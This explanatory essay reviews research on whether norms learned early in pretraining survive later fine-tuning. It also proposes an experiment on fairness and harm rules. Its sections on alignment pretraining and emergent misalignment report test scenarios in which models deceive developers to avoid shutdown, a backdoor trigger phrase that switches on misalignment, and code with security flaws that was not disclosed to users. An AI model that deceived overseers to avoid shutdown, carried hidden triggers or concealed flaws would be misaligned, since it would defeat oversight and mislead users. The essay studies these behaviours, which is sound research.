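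Moving more music into pretraining made the models worse at predicting music text just before the chemistry training, but better at it afterwards. In a related experiment, all the models trained on music until they stopped improving. They then performed about equally well, but the ones with early exposure forgot less during the chemistry training. A test given straight after a model learns something is therefore a poor guide to how long the model will retain it.

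Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified network in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, a and b. If music text calls for a strength of β, training changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = (β − ab)b and db/dt = (β − ab)a

When a and b are both zero, neither can change, no matter how much music text follows. A feature useful only for music therefore stays unused if pretraining contains no music. Post-training then has to alter features that the model also uses for other text, and the chemistry training alters them again. If pretraining contains some music, the model develops a separate feature for it. Chemistry text doesn't activate this feature, so the chemistry training doesn't change it.

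On this account, including a topic in pretraining makes it more durable, whether it comes at the start or near the end. Ordinary text describes both cheating and injury throughout, so fairness and harm norms should both benefit. The experiment also compared music mixed with web text against music on its own, rather than early pretraining against late, and the mixing may matter more than the timing. Adding 1 per cent of general text to post-training also helped the small models retain music.

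### Building safety into pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used material closer to moral norms, training models with 1.7 billion weights on several versions of a web corpus. In the fullest version, they rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and added moral lessons based on those refusals. They also put a warning tag in harmful passages, so that a method called SafeBeam can steer the finished model away from continuations likely to produce the tag.

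All the models were instruction-tuned with safety examples, then fine-tuned on school maths problems, which contain nothing harmful. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
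| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The full method, including warning tags | 8.4% |

Before the maths training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so the benefit of safety pretraining became visible only when further training disrupted their behaviour. Removing all harmful text made the results worse, perhaps because the model had never learned to recognise it. The paper credits the moral lessons with the largest gain, but in its figures they lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals.

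Maini and colleagues also compared using the tags from pretraining onwards with using them only in instruction tuning. After the maths training, the first model fulfilled about 8 per cent of harmful requests and the second about 30 per cent. The difference may not be due to timing alone, because the first model had trained on far more tagged text. It probably also had the rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons, since its result matches that of the full method.

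### Starting the safety material at different times

Members of the same team then varied when the safety material was introduced (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). They pretrained four models, each with 1.7 billion weights, on 600 billion tokens each. One model received the safety material from the beginning, one after 20 per cent of training and one after 60 per cent. The two later starters trained only on safe text until then, and the fourth model trained on safe text throughout.

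The best starting time depended on how the researchers generated the answers. Ordinary sampling picks at random from the ten most likely next tokens, while SafeBeam uses the warning tags.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to defeat refusals | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

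SafeBeam works only if the model has learned to associate the tag with harmful text, which may be why it usually did best when training included the tags from the start. With ordinary sampling, beginning with a period of safe text seemed to help.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that total exposure was not equal. If the mixture stayed constant once it began, the model that started at 0 per cent trained on it for 600 billion tokens, and the one that started at 60 per cent for 240 billion. Greater exposure could explain the cases in which the earliest start did best. Neither greater exposure nor an earlier start can explain why starting at 20 per cent beat starting at 0.

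The safety material also continued to the end of pretraining in all three models, but a test of durability would require a model that received it early and then went without it. Sam and colleagues seem to have trained only one model for each starting time, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Linear probes separated safe from unsafe text more accurately in models that had started earlier. The difference was slight without the warning tags and larger with them, which is unsurprising because the same kind of safety score determined both the probe labels and which passages got a tag. The scores combined many kinds of harmful content, so the results don't distinguish fairness norms from harm norms.

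### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its training text describes AI systems. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a late stage called "midtraining". Some models also trained on synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the text, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves either well or badly.

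The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being shut down. The base model trained without the synthetic documents chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained with documents about good behaviour throughout. On textbook scenarios with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers.

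Some of the other models received the documents only in midtraining, and the rest only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before and after the same post-training.

| Documents | When added | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 45% | 35% |
| AI behaves well | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% |
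| AI behaves well | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% |
| AI behaves well | Final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% |
| AI behaves badly | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 27% |
| AI behaves badly | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67% | 45% |
| AI behaves badly | Final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 74% | 46% |

The effect of the good examples clearly persisted through post-training. The model trained on them throughout changed least, but it also saw 11 times as many synthetic tokens as the other two models. The fairest test of timing compares midtraining with the final billion tokens, because the amounts were the same. The effect of the good examples lasted better when they came later (15 per cent against 24), while the timing of the bad examples made almost no difference.

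This comparison has its own flaws. Both stages come late in training, and the synthetic documents made up half of the final billion tokens but only about 1 per cent of midtraining. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model for each condition.

The results for documents about bad behaviour are even harder to reconcile with the idea that early learning persists. After post-training, the model trained on these documents throughout was less misaligned than the model trained on none. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Persistence may also depend on what post-training covers. The safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, not scheming by AI, so they may have had little effect on what the models had learned from the documents. But post-training did remove most of the differences between the models on personality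 tests.

### Is it timing or the volume of data?

Pretraining comes first, but it also uses far more text than later training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference in volume makes models "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. A model that predicts a dataset well therefore compresses it well. But a model has limited capacity, and Ji and colleagues assume that it compresses all its training data as one pool, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size:

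p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small amount of later fine-tuning data. The symbols |D₁|, |D₂| and |D₃| stand for their sizes, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities of a piece of text in each. Ji and colleagues show that as D₃ grows, compression of the alignment data worsens faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor of roughly

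k = |D₁| / |D₂|

With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion of alignment data, the ratio between them, k, is 1,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two connected springs, where the softer one stretches more.

In this argument, the pool is the same whichever dataset comes first, so the theorem predicts that the larger dataset resists change, not the earlier one. If the theorem applied to norms, the norm with more training text would last longer, even if the model had learned it second.

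The experiments don't separate the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its timing either. In one, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers from later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the closest losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that models resist alignment, but the loss may have been lower because the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

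In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on a smaller number of negative ones. When models had more positive training, the positivity of their reviews fell faster at first and then levelled off. Safe and unsafe conversations produced the same pattern. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which fits the theory.

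Later results fit less well with the idea that fine-tuned models are pulled back towards their pretraining behaviour. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and misalignment mostly stayed at post-training levels instead of returning to pretraining levels. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the models' behaviour did return to its starting point after fine-tuning in the opposite direction. But the models still gave the original fine-tuning data a higher probability than the base model did (an average log-probability per token of up to −2.874, compared with −3.000), which a pull towards pretraining alone doesn't explain.

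The amount of training text about a norm could also explain a link between how early a model learns it and how well it resists fine-tuning. Models tend to learn common words first, so if a norm's vocabulary is common, a model may learn the norm early and also train on more text about it. The extra text could then make the norm more durable, even if learning it early made no difference.

### Critical learning periods

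Some neural networks go through an early period when training has lasting effects. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto (2019) trained image classifiers on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the classifiers never became as accurate as those trained on sharp pictures from the start. Michael Kleinman, Achille and Soatto later found similar effects in networks that combine two sources of information, and even in simple linear networks.

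These experiments show that poor early training can limit what a network learns later, but not that a network retains what it learned first. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) has a similar result for language models. Training on abstract data before language pretraining improved later question answering, while the same amount of abstract training afterwards brought no average improvement. This shows that order affected how useful the abstract data was, not how well the model retained it.

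Studies of first and second languages come closer to testing whether early learning survives later training. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found no clear sign that speech models retain a first language better after longer exposure to it. The results of *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) also fit the known tendency of language models to forget earlier training easily. But forgetting may be incomplete. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models that switched abruptly to a new language kept internal traces of the old one after losing any measurable skill in it. A norm could likewise disappear from a model's answers and still be easier to relearn.

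### Can a little fine-tuning overturn a norm?

A small amount of fine-tuning on a narrow topic can change a model's moral behaviour more broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, whereas the original model gave none. They called this emergent misalignment. It suggests that norms from pretraining may not be very hard to dislodge.

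Pretraining on examples of good behavior doesn't seem to prevent later fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI, and no version of pretraining gave consistent protection. The effect of the good examples had survived ordinary post-training, so whether it lasts evidently depends on the kind of training that comes later.

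Fine-tuning can make a model misbehave without erasing its norms. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the training data showed the assistant writing flawed code only when a particular trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The resulting model was broadly misaligned when given the phrase but otherwise behaved normally. It must have kept whatever it needed to behave well, since removing a phrase from a prompt can't restore missing knowledge.

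Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) also found evidence that fine-tuning changes which behaviour the model expresses. They linked emergent misalignment to internal features associated with certain characters, especially a "toxic persona", and found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. We would expect a fast recovery if the norm was still there, although a capable model might also relearn a lost norm quickly.

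A more direct test would be to ask the misaligned model to judge other people's conduct. If it still called cheating unfair and hitting wrong while giving its own users bad advice, the fine-tuning would have changed its behaviour without removing its knowledge of the norms. Researchers should score fairness and harm separately, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models are much more misaligned on some questions than on others.

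### What would show that one norm outlasts the other?

The existing experiments can't show whether a fairness norm or a harm norm lasts longer. In OLMo 2 1B, both became readable within about 2,000 steps, and any gap between them was probably no more than one or two checkpoints. A gap of 1,000 steps is about 2.1 billion tokens, or roughly 0.05 per cent of the full training run. The smallest shift that Sam and colleagues tested was 120 billion tokens, nearly 60 times as large. Both norms also appear in the text for the rest of pretraining, so nearly all of the model's training on either comes after both have become readable.

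A better experiment could use two invented rules that ordinary text doesn't teach. In a fictional fishing town, for example, a fairness rule might give the first fish to whoever mended the net, and a harm rule might forbid waking sleepers with cold water. The researcher would write a set of documents about each rule, matched in length and difficulty, and add one set in an early window of pretraining and the other in a late window. Half of the models would get the fairness documents first, and the other half would get the harm documents first. Both windows would need the same learning rate and the same share of rule documents.

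After pretraining, the researcher would fine-tune copies of each model on text that breaks one of the rules, then measure how much of the model's original accuracy above chance remained. The results might look like this:

| | Learned early | Learned late |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule | 60% retained | 50% retained |
| Harm rule | 70% retained | 60% retained |

Averaging over the two rules gives the effect of timing:

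½ × [(60 − 50) + (70 − 60)] = 10 points in favour of early learning

Averaging over the two windows gives the effect of the rule itself:

½ × [(70 − 60) + (60 − 50)] = 10 points in favour of harm

A researcher who tested only models that learned fairness first would find 60 per cent in both cases and might conclude that neither timing nor the type of norm matters.

The test also needs two fine-tuning sets, one violating fairness norms and one violating harm norms, that push equally hard against the norms they violate. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), examples that differ most from what an aligned model would predict do the most to undo its alignment. The two sets should therefore match both in number of tokens and in how probable their text is under the model before fine-tuning.

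The late-window rule would have an advantage because the models would have trained on it more recently when fine-tuning began. A long stretch of neutral text after that window would reduce this advantage, and testing both rules just before fine-tuning would measure how much remained. The models would already have learned something about fairness and harm in general, so the result would apply more directly to new rules than to the underlying norms.

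Models with 135 million weights, the size Feng and colleagues used, should be small enough to train several times in each order. The researcher could then repeat the experiment with the windows closer together, down to about 1,000 steps apart. If the effect of timing vanished at that distance, the order in which a model first learns fairness and harm would probably have little effect on which norm lasts longer.
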